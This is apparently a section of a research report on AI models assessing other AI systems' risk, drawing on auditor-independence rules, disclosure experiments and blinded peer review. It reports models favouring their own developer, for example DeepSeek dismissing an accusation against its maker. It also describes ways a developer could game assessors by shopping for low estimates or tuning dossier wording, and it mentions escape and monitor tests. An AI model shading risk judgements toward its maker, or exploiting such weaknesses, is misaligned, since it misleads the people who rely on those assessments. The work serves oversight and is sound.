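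Adding different kinds of models can help more than adding more of the strongest ones. Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones. On the safety comparisons, this raised the effective number from 2.0 to 3.1 and the majority's accuracy from 67% to 71%. On the general comparisons, it doubled the effective number, but the mixed panel was less accurate (91.5%) than GPT, Claude and Grok alone (93.3%). Li, Yu and Li improved small panels slightly by replacing one or two of the most accurate judges with weaker ones that made different mistakes. They needed the correct answers to find those replacements, so an operator assessing risk would have to look for them using related questions with known answers, such as whether a particular defence had stopped a particular attack.

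Three assessors from different developers seem a sensible starting point. In Acharya and colleagues' experiments, adding a second and third judge produced most of the improvement, and a fourth made little difference.

### Are rivals' models neutral?

The model at the start of this section assumes that B and C have no stake in Alder, but Birch and Cedar compete with Alder, so their models might judge it too harshly. Suppose A leans 2 points in Alder's favour while B and C each lean 1 point against it. The average of all three is then unbiased, and recusing A makes it 1 point too high.

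Finke and Casper found favouritism in discussions of bad news by comparing how models treated their own company with how they treated others. A model that was neutral about its maker and harsh towards rivals would therefore score the same as one that was kind to its maker and neutral towards rivals. One of their examples seems to show both kindness to the maker and harshness towards a rival. Asked whether DeepSeek needed more regulation after OpenAI accused it of improperly taking OpenAI's data, DeepSeek V4 Pro dismissed the accusation as an unsubstantiated claim by a competitor and brought up the copyright lawsuits against OpenAI. The researchers picked this answer because it was unusually favourable to DeepSeek, so it shows only that such answers occur.

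Models can also favour a rival developer's model. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) had models score one another's answers with and without names, and found that judges of different national origin gave the same established model higher scores once they knew its name. In one set of ten reasoning questions, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B raised its scores for an OpenAI model by 2.4 points, a result just short of statistical significance. Names had a negligible effect on plain factual questions. With so little data, it is safest to assume that B and C may be biased for or against Alder. It is better to give them a blinded dossier, or to compare their estimates for Alder with their estimates for an unnamed developer, than to assume that outsiders are neutral.

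Some rules for combining scores protect against bias in only one direction. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) took the lower of two scores, from a GPT judge and a Gemini judge, so that neither could inflate a result alone. The equivalent for risk is to take the highest estimate. This would stop A from making Alder's system look safe, but it would let B alone make the system look dangerous. The highest of several noisy estimates is also too high on average, even if no model is biased.

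A unanimity rule works similarly for yes-or-no decisions. In *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026), a panel accepted a piece of AI-written database code only if every judge approved it. Three assessors who each wrongly approve 20% of dangerous systems would all approve the same system in only 0.8% of cases if their mistakes were independent, but in 20% if they all made the same mistakes.

### Should assessors see one another's answers?

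Discussion could help the panel if C has noticed something that A and B missed, but it could also make them agree for no good reason. Choi, Zhu and Li studied this in *When Identity Skews Debate* (October 2025), using small and mid-sized open models. Several copies of a model answered a question. Each copy then saw its own answer and another copy's, with labels showing which was which, and answered again.

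When the two answers differed, most models deferred to the other copy. Qwen2.5-32B did so on 80% of medical questions and kept its own answer on 19%. After the researchers removed the labels, it chose the other copy's answer 51% of the time and its own 49%. Identical copies should split about evenly if they respond only to content, so the researchers treat the change in the gap between the two rates as the effect of the labels:

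identity bias = (share switching − share staying) with labels − (share switching − share staying) without labels.

For Qwen2.5-32B, this is 0.608 − 0.024, or about 0.58. The value was positive in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, so the labels usually made models more deferential. Removing the labels also improved the outcome. On the medical questions, Qwen2.5-32B's rate of abandoning a right answer for a wrong one fell by 64%, while its rate of correcting a wrong answer fell by only 15%.

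The labels in this study showed only whose answer was whose, without naming any developer, and the questions had definite answers. The danger may be greater for risk estimates, because an assessor cannot check a probability and may simply copy it. If discussion raised the correlation between A, B and C from 0.5 to 0.8, their effective number would fall from 1.5 to about 1.15, even though they would look more certain.

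The operator should therefore first record a separate estimate from each assessor. The assessors can then exchange their reasons, without names or numbers, and give second estimates. If C writes that the incident log shows two break-ins through the same unpatched fault, A and B can check the log. Publishing both rounds lets readers see whether the assessors agreed before they exchanged reasons.

### Reading agreement and disagreement

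Agreement between A, B and C is weaker evidence than it seems if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that half of all systems are safe and that each assessor classifies 80% of systems correctly. If their mistakes are independent and all three say "safe", the chance that they are right is 0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³), or 98.5%. If they always make the same mistakes, the chance is only 80%. In Kohli's first set, all nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, while independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. In SynthAVE, by contrast, an expert checked 100 unanimous verdicts and found no errors. How far to trust agreement depends on the task, so a reader needs evidence from similar questions.

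Treating judges' votes on the same question as separate evidence can make a result look better supported than it is. Hossain and colleagues had ten judges compare two sets of replies on 100 questions, which gave 1,000 votes. A test that counted every vote separately found a significant difference in 79% of their samples, compared with 52% for a test that counted each question as one observation. For the same reason, a report on AI risk shouldn't present ten assessors' answers about one system as ten separate pieces of evidence.

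The likely cause of a disagreement depends on which model disagrees. If only A's estimate is low, its tie to Alder is an obvious possible cause, and the operator can recuse A after checking any facts it cites. If only B's estimate is high, the cause may be rivalry, or B may have found a real fault. Suppose A and C estimate 3% and B estimates 30%, because B noticed that the system's emergency stop had never worked in testing. The average is 12% and the median is 3%. Using the median would effectively discard B's estimate, although only B read the dossier properly. The operator should read an outlier's reasons before choosing a formula and check any claim that could change the decision.

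If all three models' estimates are far apart and no decisive fact supports any of them, the evidence is probably too weak to support a single number, and the panel should report the range and pass the case to people. SynthAVE's results support this use of disagreement. When more than 85% of the votes agreed, the most common answer was right 98.8% of the time by the study's labels, but when fewer than half agreed, it was right 65.1% of the time.

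If people reviewed only the cases where the models disagreed, they would miss the errors that the models share. They should also check a random sample of the cases where the panel agreed, as Scarinci and colleagues did in their audit, which overturned 12 of 400 verdicts. If 5% of the agreed verdicts are wrong, a sample of about 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

Human reviewers may have read the same sources as the models, so for some questions a direct test is better than another opinion. If A, B and C all think that attackers can't get past Alder's access controls, a security team can try. Past outcomes can also reveal a bias the models share. If a panel had given 200 earlier systems a 9% risk each, about 18 should have had a serious incident. If 30 did, the number expected at a true risk of 15%, that would be about three standard deviations above 18, and the operator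 would have good reason to raise the panel's next estimate. No such record exists for catastrophes, so the operator can test only the steps that would lead to one, for example by checking whether the system can escape its test environment or whether its monitor detects the attempt.

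## Independence rules for human auditors and how far they carry over

If Alder chooses a panel's members, writes its prompt and decides which results to publish, it can push the risk estimate down even when every assessor is neutral. Company audits have a similar weakness because the audited company normally pays the auditor, and accountants have long had rules to limit the company's influence.

Many professional bodies base their rules on the code of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA). The accountancy body ACCA (2026) issues its members an edition of the code that groups threats to an auditor's independence into five kinds.

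| Threat | How it distorts an audit | Usual rules for people |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | A financial or other interest sways the auditor | Bans on owning the client's shares, limits on fees |
| Self-review | The auditor relies on its own firm's earlier work without judging it properly | Bans on bookkeeping and many other services for the client |
| Advocacy | The auditor promotes the client's position and loses objectivity | Bans on promoting the client's shares or arguing its case in court |
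| Familiarity | A long or close relationship makes the auditor too sympathetic | Rotation, limits on family ties and on moving jobs between auditor and client |
| Intimidation | Pressure deters the auditor from acting objectively | Outside oversight, withdrawal if the pressure is too strong |

An auditor who finds a serious threat to their independence must remove its cause, reduce it with safeguards or decline the work. Auditors must also avoid circumstances that would make a reasonable and informed outsider doubt their objectivity, even if they are unbiased. The full rules have separate sections on matters such as loans, gifts and lawsuits (see the overview in IESBA, 2025).

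Some of these rules are also law. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricted the other services that auditors may sell to their clients, created a body to oversee auditors and made the lead audit partner step down after five years. Three former heads of the US markets regulator wanted companies to change their whole audit firm regularly, but Congress did not require this. The EU adopted such a rule in 2014 for listed companies, banks and insurers, with a basic ten-year limit that member states can extend. Under both systems, the audited company still chooses its auditor, through its board or its shareholders.

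### Self-interest

An accountant who owns shares in Alder can sell them before the audit, but any tendency model A has to favour Alder is in its weights. Only further training could remove it, and Alder does that training. This leaves the operator with safeguards, such as blinding, or recusal. The operator has to decide on recusal because A will usually answer whatever question it receives.

The Code's rule on networks can also help in deciding how far recusal should reach. An audit firm must be independent of the clients of every other firm in its network. Cooperating firms form a network if, for example, they share owners, profits, a brand or a significant part of their professional resources. Sharing only audit manuals is unlikely to count as significant, but sharing staff may well. By analogy, two assessors built on the same weights belong to one network, while two that share only public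 web pages as training data probably don't.

Distillation, in which one model is trained on another's answers, is harder to classify. Audit firms form a network only if they mean to cooperate, and if Moonshot did train Kimi K3 on Claude's answers, it did so against Anthropic's wishes. That would be a reason to treat human auditors as separate. The independence of two models depends instead on whether the student picked up its teacher's judgement, which can happen without the consent of the teacher's developer.

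The people involved have ordinary financial interests. Alder wants to release its system, and the company running the assessment wants Alder's business next year. The rules on fees and appointments apply to them directly, and a large experiment has tested what happens when those rules change.

### The Gujarat experiment

In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions three times a year. Existing safeguards barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator decertify firms that filed false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so auditors were presumably skipping some of the measurements.

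Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 plants over two years. About half the plants went on choosing and paying their auditors. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
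- They sent engineering colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, they paid for accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeats earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, false reporting was routine. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' figures were just under the limit, compared with 19% of the repeats. Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the limits was 29 percentage points higher in the auditors' reports than in the repeats. The new system cut this gap by 23 points, or about 80%.

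Six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than in the comparison group, mostly because the dirtiest plants had cut their emissions. The size of this effect is less certain than the change in reporting, because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed.

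Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. But the auditors' reported pollution figures jumped when accuracy-based pay began, which suggests that the pay mattered. The earlier safeguards, including rotation and the threat of losing a certificate, had evidently not been enough.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the plants they were randomly assigned to. The reform therefore changed how the same auditors behaved, rather than merely bringing in more honest ones. This part of the result doesn't carry over to a model, because A has the same weights whoever pays for the assessment, and a bonus gives it no reason to be more careful. The company that runs A is much more like a Gujarat auditor, since it can cut corners and wants to be hired again.

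### Who chooses the assessor

Random assignment would still help with AI assessors, because it would stop Alder from shopping for a low estimate. Suppose Alder can choose among five neutral assessors whose estimates are independent and normally distributed around 9%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The lowest of the five will average about 6.7%, which is 1.16 standard deviations below the mean. If Alder also varies the prompt and has 20 such estimates to choose from, the lowest will average about 5.3%.

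That is lower than the 6% that A gave in the substitution test, and Alder would have obtained it without using its own model. A rule that excluded A but let Alder choose freely among the others would therefore allow a larger source of error than the one it removed.

A scheme modelled on Gujarat would give these choices to a body outside Alder. That body would fix the prompt in advance, draw the assessors at random after Alder submitted the dossier, pay for the runs from a fee charged to all developers, and publish every result. A second team would then repeat a random sample of the assessments.

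The repeat checks would be weaker than those in Gujarat, where the colleges could measure the pollution directly. The second team could confirm that the operator had reported every run and that the dossier matched Alder's internal records, but not that 9% was correct. Paying operators for accuracy would likewise work only for incidents that happen often enough to be counted.

### Self-review

Before 2002, many auditors were in effect checking work that their own firms had sold to the client. By 2000, many accounting firms earned more from consulting than from auditing, as Cain notes in the dissertation *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. ACCA still regularly finds breaches of independence, including self-review, when it inspects audit firms.

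A model can easily end up in the same position. Before anyone asks A for a risk estimate, it may have written some of the system's code, designed the tests or summarised the incident log. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report comes close to this, because one Claude model screened the contractors' conversations and another reviewed the report. Under the Code, the threat covers earlier work by anyone in the same firm, so it would presumably also cover earlier work by another model from the same developer.

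When auditors discover a breach of independence, one remedy is for different people to redo the affected work. A new session of the same model doesn't achieve this, because it has the same blind spots. The operator needs an assessor from another model lineage and a record of which model produced each part of the dossier. If several models helped, the operator can at least make sure that none of them assesses its own part.

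### Advocacy

A model becomes a client's advocate mainly through its instructions. If Alder asks A to write the case for releasing the system and then, in the same session, asks how risky the system is, A's own argument will be in its context when it answers. An assigned role can change a verdict, as it did in the upgrade scenarios of Migliarini and colleagues.

The remedy is easier for models than for people. A lawyer who has spent a year defending Alder can't forget the case, but an operator can start a fresh session of A with a neutral prompt and none of the earlier context. This won't help if Alder has trained A to protect the company's reputation, in which case the operator still needs blinding or recusal.

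### Familiarity

Rotating human auditors protects against sympathy that builds up over years of working together. An AI assessor that starts every session without memory has no such history, so it should treat Alder's hundredth dossier the same way as the first. Replacing A with a newer model from Alder wouldn't give a fresh view in any case.

A better reason to rotate assessors is that Alder can become familiar with them. Alder can send B 10,000 drafts of the dossier and keep the phrases that lower B's estimate, which no company could do with a human auditor and its accounts. Drawing the assessor after Alder submits the dossier makes this harder but not impossible, since models share many of their errors and a phrase that misleads B may also mislead C.

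Rotation makes it harder to compare estimates across years. If the estimate for Alder falls from 9% to 6% in the year that C replaces B, readers can't tell whether Alder's system became safer. Both assessors should therefore judge the same dossiers for one year.

### Intimidation

A client can threaten to dismiss its auditor or sue it. Neither threat works on a model, although a model may still give an insistent user a more agreeable answer. The people who run the assessment face the pressure instead, especially if they depend on Alder for access to the system. A fixed term, guaranteed access and a right to publish would protect them much as outside oversight protects auditors.

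But a model that can't be threatened also can't be deterred. An auditor who signs a false report may lose a licence or face a lawsuit, while A has no licence. Deterrence requires a person or company to sign the risk estimate and be liable for it. It also requires someone to check the work, since the threat of decertification had little effect in Gujarat before the repeat readings began.

Some threats to independence require auditors to decline the work. An AI assessor can be kept away from its own developer's systems, but this doesn't remove any conflict of interest that comes from being an AI. The US Supreme Court faced a similar problem in 1980, in a case about the pay of federal judges, including its own members. It ruled anyway because every judge who could have heard the case had the same interest in it. That reasoning applies only when nobody else can decide, but human experts can judge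 AI risk, even if they are scarce.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

Where removing a conflict is difficult, regulators usually require people to disclose it. *The Limits of Transparency*, by Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, found that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure. Models sometimes disclose conflicts without being asked. Claude often did so in the AI Bubble task while still favouring Anthropic.

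*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) showed that disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire. In the experiment, which Cain's dissertation describes in detail, 147 students acted as advisers or estimators. The advisers examined six jars of coins closely and suggested a value for each. The estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from a metre away, read the advice and made their own estimate. Estimators earned more for being accurate. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, while others earned more when the estimate was too high.

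| Adviser's pay depended on | Average advice | Excess over the adviser's private estimate | Estimator's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate estimate | $16.48 | $0.82 | $5.25 |
| A high estimate, not disclosed | $20.16 | $3.32 | $5.14 |
| A high estimate, disclosed | $24.16 | $7.10 | $6.69 |

Disclosure more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration. The estimators discounted the advice somewhat more, but not enough to make up for this. The researchers suggest that advisers may have exaggerated to offset the discount they expected, and may have felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned.

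The coin jars were an imperfect test because students tended to undervalue them (the true average was $18.16), so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the true value. Cain and the same colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with house prices, which the students estimated more accurately. Disclosure again raised the conflicted advisers' average suggestion, from about $236,000 to $255,000, although the houses had sold for about $190,000.

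Later work showed that the result depends on whether advisers can avoid the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, had advisers tell others how many dots in a large grid were filled in. When the advisers had no choice about their pay, disclosure raised their average exaggeration from 29 dots to 92. When they could choose between conflicted and unconflicted pay, 63% chose the conflict if it would stay secret, but only 33% did if they had to disclose it. With that choice, disclosure reduced average exaggeration from 62 dots to 8 and raised the share of recipients who came within ten dots of the right answer from 14% to 35%.

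Professional norms may also affect how well disclosure works. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure can reduce bias where people expect advisers to put clients first. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, are sceptical of such findings, arguing that disclosure did well in experiments that made it obvious when an adviser was lying, whereas most real bias is unintentional and hard to prove.

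### Disclosure by a model

A can't choose its developer, so it is in a similar position to the advisers who couldn't avoid their conflict. Disclosure wouldn't necessarily make A exaggerate, because the proposed causes are guilt and strategy, and there is no evidence that either affects a model when it discloses a conflict. Cain and Banker's point about unintentional bias seems more relevant to a model.

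Requiring A to begin with "I was made by Alder" might also bias its estimate. In experiments by Lehr and colleagues, a single line stating a model's identity was enough to make the model prefer its own name, and A would produce a similar line just before its estimate. Nobody appears to have tested whether this changes the estimate. An operator could test it by requiring the statement in half the sessions and keeping everything else the same. Until then, it would be safer for the operator's software to add the disclosure after A has answered.

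The disclosure may not help readers much either. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered factual questions after seeing a suggested figure that was much too high or too low. Warning them that the figure's source was trying to push their answers up or down did not detectably change how much it influenced them. A reader who sees "4%" with a note about Alder will probably still start from 4%, so the estimates from B and C should appear beside it.

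Disclosure is more promising when it is required of the people who choose the assessor, because those people can avoid the conflict. If Alder had to publish which models it tried, with which prompts and how many times, it would be embarrassing for it to rely on A or report only the lowest estimate. Sah and Loewenstein's results suggest that some developers would then choose an outside assessor.

### Independent audits and auditors' own AI tools

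The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls for qualified independent evaluators to test the models that pose the greatest risks, with some exceptions. The developer appoints the evaluator, just as plants in Gujarat appointed their own auditors before the experiment.

These evaluators will probably use AI themselves, and accountants are already working out what that means for them. Technology-related revisions to the IESBA code took effect in December 2024. In the talk *Ethics is not the constraint on AI assurance. It is the foundation*, IESBA director Peres Jorge (2026) reports that the board's technology experts think adoption is outpacing both governance and understanding. IESBA (2026) published staff guidance on emerging technologies in July and said that its next publication would address AI. According to ICAEW's *Seven ways technology can challenge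 ethics* (2026), the risks covered in the guidance include opacity and autonomy. Buttery (2026), in *IESBA issues snapshot on the ethical implications of using technology, including AI*, adds that technology may create new threats to independence.

The Code warns accountants about automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output even when there is reason to doubt it, and about relying too heavily on technology. Both warnings concern how much an auditor trusts a tool, but in AI audits it also matters who made the tool. An audit firm can normally buy a client's products on ordinary commercial terms without losing its independence. This is sensible for spreadsheets, because a spreadsheet adds up its maker's accounts the same way as anyone else's. A firm with no shares in Alder and no other ties to it could likewise license A to read Alder's incident logs and draft the findings. The firm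 would pass the usual checks even though much of the judgement came from Alder's own model. Rules for AI audits should therefore require firms to list the models they used and bar them from using a developer's models for any judgement about that developer.

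## Blind peer review and blinded trials compared with blinded AI assessors

Audit rules are mostly meant to keep people with a conflict of interest from judging. Scientific journals and medical trials often let such people judge but hide the information that might sway them. Researchers have tested this practice on people for decades, but their results may not hold for AI assessors.

In single-blind review, the reviewers of a scientific paper know who wrote it, but the authors don't know who reviewed it, so a reviewer can safely criticise a powerful colleague. In double-blind review, the reviewers don't know the authors' names either and have to judge the paper without relying on the authors' reputations. Hiding Alder's name from assessor A is like hiding the authors' names from the reviewers. Hiding A's name from Alder also helps, because it makes it harder for Alder to tailor the dossier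 to A.

### Famous and unknown authors

Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, ran an experiment at a computer science conference with 500 papers. They assigned each paper to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and affiliations and two who couldn't. They then modelled the chance p that a reviewer who saw the names would recommend the paper:

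ln(p / (1 − p)) = constant + a × quality + b × top company + c × top university + d × famous author + other author traits.

The blind reviewers' scores served as the measure of quality. At equal quality, the odds of a positive review from reviewers who saw the names were 2.10 times as high for papers from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook, 1.58 times as high for papers from top universities and 1.63 times as high for papers with a famous author. An increase of 2.10 times in the odds would raise a 25% chance of a positive review to 41%. The average score was about the same with and without names, so the names mainly changed which papers did well.

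Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019), in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review*, showed that this method can find a bias where none exists. Two blind reviewers' scores for the same paper had a correlation of only 0.38, so the scores were a rough measure of quality. If top companies write better papers, some of the quality that the blind scores missed will look like an effect of the company's name. In simulations without bias, a test meant to raise a false alarm 5% of the time could do so more than half the time. Reviewers also bid for the papers they wanted, and those who saw the names favoured top institutions, so the two groups may have differed in more than whether they saw the names. Stelmakh and colleagues don't claim that the bias was absent.

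*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) avoided both problems by using a single paper. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, had written it with Sabiou Inoua, a little-known researcher at the same university. A finance journal sent it to reviewers with only Smith's name, only Inoua's name, or no name. The main comparison uses 313 reviews by people whose invitation had named no author, so the name couldn't influence who agreed to review.

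| Author shown | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision or accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| None | 48% | 28% | 24% |
| Smith | 23% | 19% | 59% |

Smith's name raised the reviewers' ratings on all six of the journal's standard questions, including whether the figures and tables were appropriate. The name must have caused the differences, but their size may not be typical, because few authors are as famous as Smith and the experiment used only one paper. The experiment also can't show which group of reviewers was right.

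### How often reviewers guess the author

Blinding fails if reviewers can work out who wrote the paper. For *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review* (2017), Le Goues, Brun and colleagues asked reviewers at three software conferences to name an author if they thought they knew one. Between 74% and 90% of the reviews contained no correct guess. When reviewers did guess, they were right 72% to 85% of the time. Experts guessed more often than other reviewers but were generally no more accurate.

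The figures look worse when counted by paper. At least one reviewer correctly named an author for 25% of the papers at one conference, 44% at another and 50% at the third. Some reviewers who left the question blank may also have suspected who an author was.

The conference on programming language design accepted 22% of papers whose reviewers guessed authorship correctly, 25% of those whose reviewers guessed wrongly, and 7% of those with no guess. The similar rates for correct and wrong guesses suggest that recognising the authors was not what helped a paper. Reviewers may have been more willing to guess when a paper seemed good enough to come from someone they had heard of.

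### Where blinding changed little

In 2018 a leading machine-learning conference, ICLR, switched from single-blind to double-blind review. Sun, Danfa and Teplitskiy (2021), in *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?*, found that scores fell for the third of papers with the most prestigious authors and did not clearly change for the rest. Acceptance decisions hardly changed, probably because many of the prestigious authors' papers were good enough to get in anyway. In risk assessment, too, a small bias would change a decision only near a threshold. If a developer may release any system with an estimated risk below 10%, a bias of one percentage point changes the decision when it lowers the estimate from 10.5% to 9.5%, but not when it lowers it from 5% to 4%.

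Blinding can also affect one bias and not another. *Double-blind peer review affects reviewer ratings and editor decisions* (2023) reports a randomised trial at an ecology journal. Authors from richer or more English-speaking countries did much better only when reviewers knew who they were. Hiding names did not change the differences between male and female authors. Tomkins and colleagues describe an older experiment with 1,498 economics papers, in which blinding made no significant difference for authors at the highest- or lowest-ranked institutions.

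Nakamura, Mann and colleagues (2021), in *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers*, had reviewers score 1,200 applications to the US National Institutes of Health in both original and redacted form. Redacting and checking an application took between 4 and 12 hours, and reviewers still named the applicant or research group in about 22% of the redacted reviews. Among applications matched on their earlier scores and other features, white scientists' applications scored better than Black scientists' by 0.20 standard deviations in the original form and 0.10 in the redacted form, but this reduction was not statistically significant in the researchers' pre-planned test (p = 0.17).

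Redaction narrowed the gap by lowering the white scientists' scores, without raising the Black scientists' scores. White scientists may have lost an unfair advantage, or redaction may have done more damage to better-written applications. An operator who blinds a dossier faces the same ambiguity.

### Two assessors for the same patient

In medical trials, an outcome assessor judges each patient's outcome, such as whether a wound has healed. An assessor who knows which patients received the new treatment may see more improvement in those patients. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) measured this effect in 21 trials, with 4,391 patients, in which both a blinded and an unblinded assessor had judged the same outcome.

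For each assessor, they divided the odds of failure (such as an unhealed wound) under the new treatment by the odds of failure in the comparison group. This is the odds ratio, and a value below 1 favours the treatment. They then calculated

ratio of odds ratios = unblinded odds ratio / blinded odds ratio.

On average, the odds ratio from unblinded assessors was 0.64 times the one from blinded assessors (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96). If blinded assessors found an odds ratio of 0.80, unblinded assessors would typically find about 0.51, which makes the treatment look much more effective.

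The design is informative because the blinded and unblinded assessors judge largely the same patients in the same trial. When researchers instead compare blinded trials with separate unblinded ones, the patients, treatments and quality of the work may all differ. The assessors could still differ in ways other than blinding, for example if a nurse examined the wound and a surgeon saw only a photograph.

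In the 12 trials with the necessary data, the two assessors typically agreed on 78% of patients. Across the trials, reclassifying about 3% of patients would typically have removed the bias. High agreement is therefore weak evidence that knowing the treatment didn't bias the assessor. An AI assessor could likewise give most systems the same verdict whether or not it saw their names, and still favour its own developer in the few cases that were hard to judge.

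In *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (2020), Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, again including Hróbjartsson, compared separate trials and reached a different result. In 46 sets of trials with subjective outcomes, the ratio for unblinded assessors was 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18), which suggests no average bias. They suggest that either blinding matters less than people think or differences between the trials hid its effect. They recommend that trials continue to use blinding.

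The paired comparisons are better evidence that the bias exists. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a later review, rates the evidence from comparisons within trials as moderately certain and that from comparisons between trials as less certain. But the 21 paired trials were mostly about surgery and other procedures, so the average of 0.64 may not be typical of medicine as a whole. Individual trials ranged from 0.02 to 14.4, and some were biased against the new treatment. Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against using the average to correct other trials. For the same reason, nobody should correct A's estimate by the average bias of other assessors.

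### What is easier with a model

Because A's sessions share no memory, A can judge both the blinded and the named version of a dossier. This gives the paired design used in medicine without its main weakness, because the same model makes both assessments. The operator can also repeat the assessment of each version many times, while Tomkins and colleagues had only two reviewers per paper in each group.

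People also choose what they review. In the experiment by Huber and colleagues, 38.5% of those who replied agreed to review the paper when the invitation named Smith, and 28.5% when it named Inoua. Those who agreed despite seeing Inoua's name were also milder than reviewers who received an anonymous invitation. An AI assessor normally judges whatever the operator gives it, so such selection rarely arises unless the model refuses some requests.

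A human reviewer always knows her own name and employer, so own-identity blinding has no close human equivalent. It worked on some older AI models, but current ones can usually identify their own model family, so this advantage over human review is shrinking.

### What is harder with a model

The conference that Tomkins and colleagues studied had 242 reviewers, who read about eight papers each. A reviewer with a private grudge against one university could harm only a few papers, and another reviewer might have the opposite bias. If every operator uses A, its bias affects every dossier. Suppose reviewers' personal biases are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The average bias of 100 reviewers will then have a standard deviation of 0.2 points. If A has a 2-point bias, the average of 100 sessions will still be about 2 points off. The difference between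 human reviewers and A is smaller for biases that people share, such as respect for Smith's reputation.

Blinding is also likely to fail for several AI assessors at once. When one conference reviewer recognised an author, the paper's other reviewers often did not. But all sessions of A have the same training, so if one recognises Alder's system, most of the others probably will too. B and C may also recognise it, because their developers trained them on many of the same public texts. The finding that most human reviews contain no correct guess therefore can't be applied to a panel of models.

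Training data can defeat blinding in a way the operator can't undo. Huber and colleagues kept their paper offline until they had collected the reviews, so no reviewer could look up the authors. An operator can switch off A's web search, but can't remove what A learned from a published incident report during training. Publishing documents after a review doesn't affect human reviewers who have already finished, but it can make those documents unsuitable for testing later models, which may have trained on them.

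A single leak can affect many assessments at once. In November 2025 a fault in OpenReview, which many conferences use to manage reviews, exposed the links between authors, papers and reviewers at several conferences. If a key holder's codes leaked in a similar way, they could end up in the training data of future assessors. Even without a leak, anonymised papers contain clues to their authors, according to *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), which describes double-blind review as a "probabilistic safeguard".

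### Does it work for models because it works for people?

The inference from people to models depends on several claims, and experimenters have tested some of them directly on models.

| Claim | Evidence from people | Evidence from models |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing a name changes judgements | Strong for authors' reputations | Direct, but not for estimates of AI risk |
| Hiding the name removes the change | Good in some settings, weak in others | Direct, for word choices, grading and story selections |
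| Redaction hides the identity | Usually true for a single reviewer | Direct, and often false for text by the largest developers' models |
| Blinded judgements are more accurate | Limited | Direct in finance, with mixed results |
| All this holds for judgements of AI risk | None | None, so it rests on analogy |

The effect of an author's reputation has been measured directly in AI models. In *Who Pays for Open Review?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had five models, three from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, rate 600 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Each model rated the same paper without an author line and with a line describing the author as little known, mid-career or very famous. All the models except GPT-5.6 Sol gave higher ratings when the author was described as very famous than when the author was described as little known, by 0.2 to 0.6 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

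The average effect is uncertain. Zhao and colleagues report a gap of 0.32 points in one analysis and 0.18 in another, for what seems to be the same set-up. The models may also have seen some of the papers in training. Zhao and colleagues point out that this would affect every version of a paper equally. But a model that recognised a paper might ignore a false description of its author, which would make the measured effect too small.

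They also found that in ICLR's human reviews, ratings rose with the prestige of the authors' institutions, and rose faster when an online preprint had made the names easy to find. The extra rise was 0.06 to 0.19 points across the whole range of prestige. The models received an explicit description of someone with over 100,000 citations, while many human reviewers probably never looked for the preprint, so the models' larger figures don't show that they are more biased than people.

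A bigger gap in the analogy is that most of the peer review evidence concerns status, whereas own-developer bias is closer to favouring one's own group. *Prestige over merit* (2025) distinguishes a preference for high-status authors from a preference for authors similar to the reviewer. Tomkins and colleagues tested whether reviewers favoured papers from their own country and found no clear effect (odds 1.15 times as high, p = 0.56). An experiment showing deference to a Nobel laureate is therefore weak evidence that A will favour Alder, but good evidence that A might defer to any developer with a strong reputation for safety.

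Medical trials seem a closer match, because an assessor who works on a trial may hope that the treatment succeeds. But Hróbjartsson and colleagues found no significant link between assessors' involvement in a trial and the size of the bias (p = 0.60), though with only 21 trials they could easily have missed one. The experiments that told models which work was their own are more relevant to bias towards one's own side than anything in the human studies.

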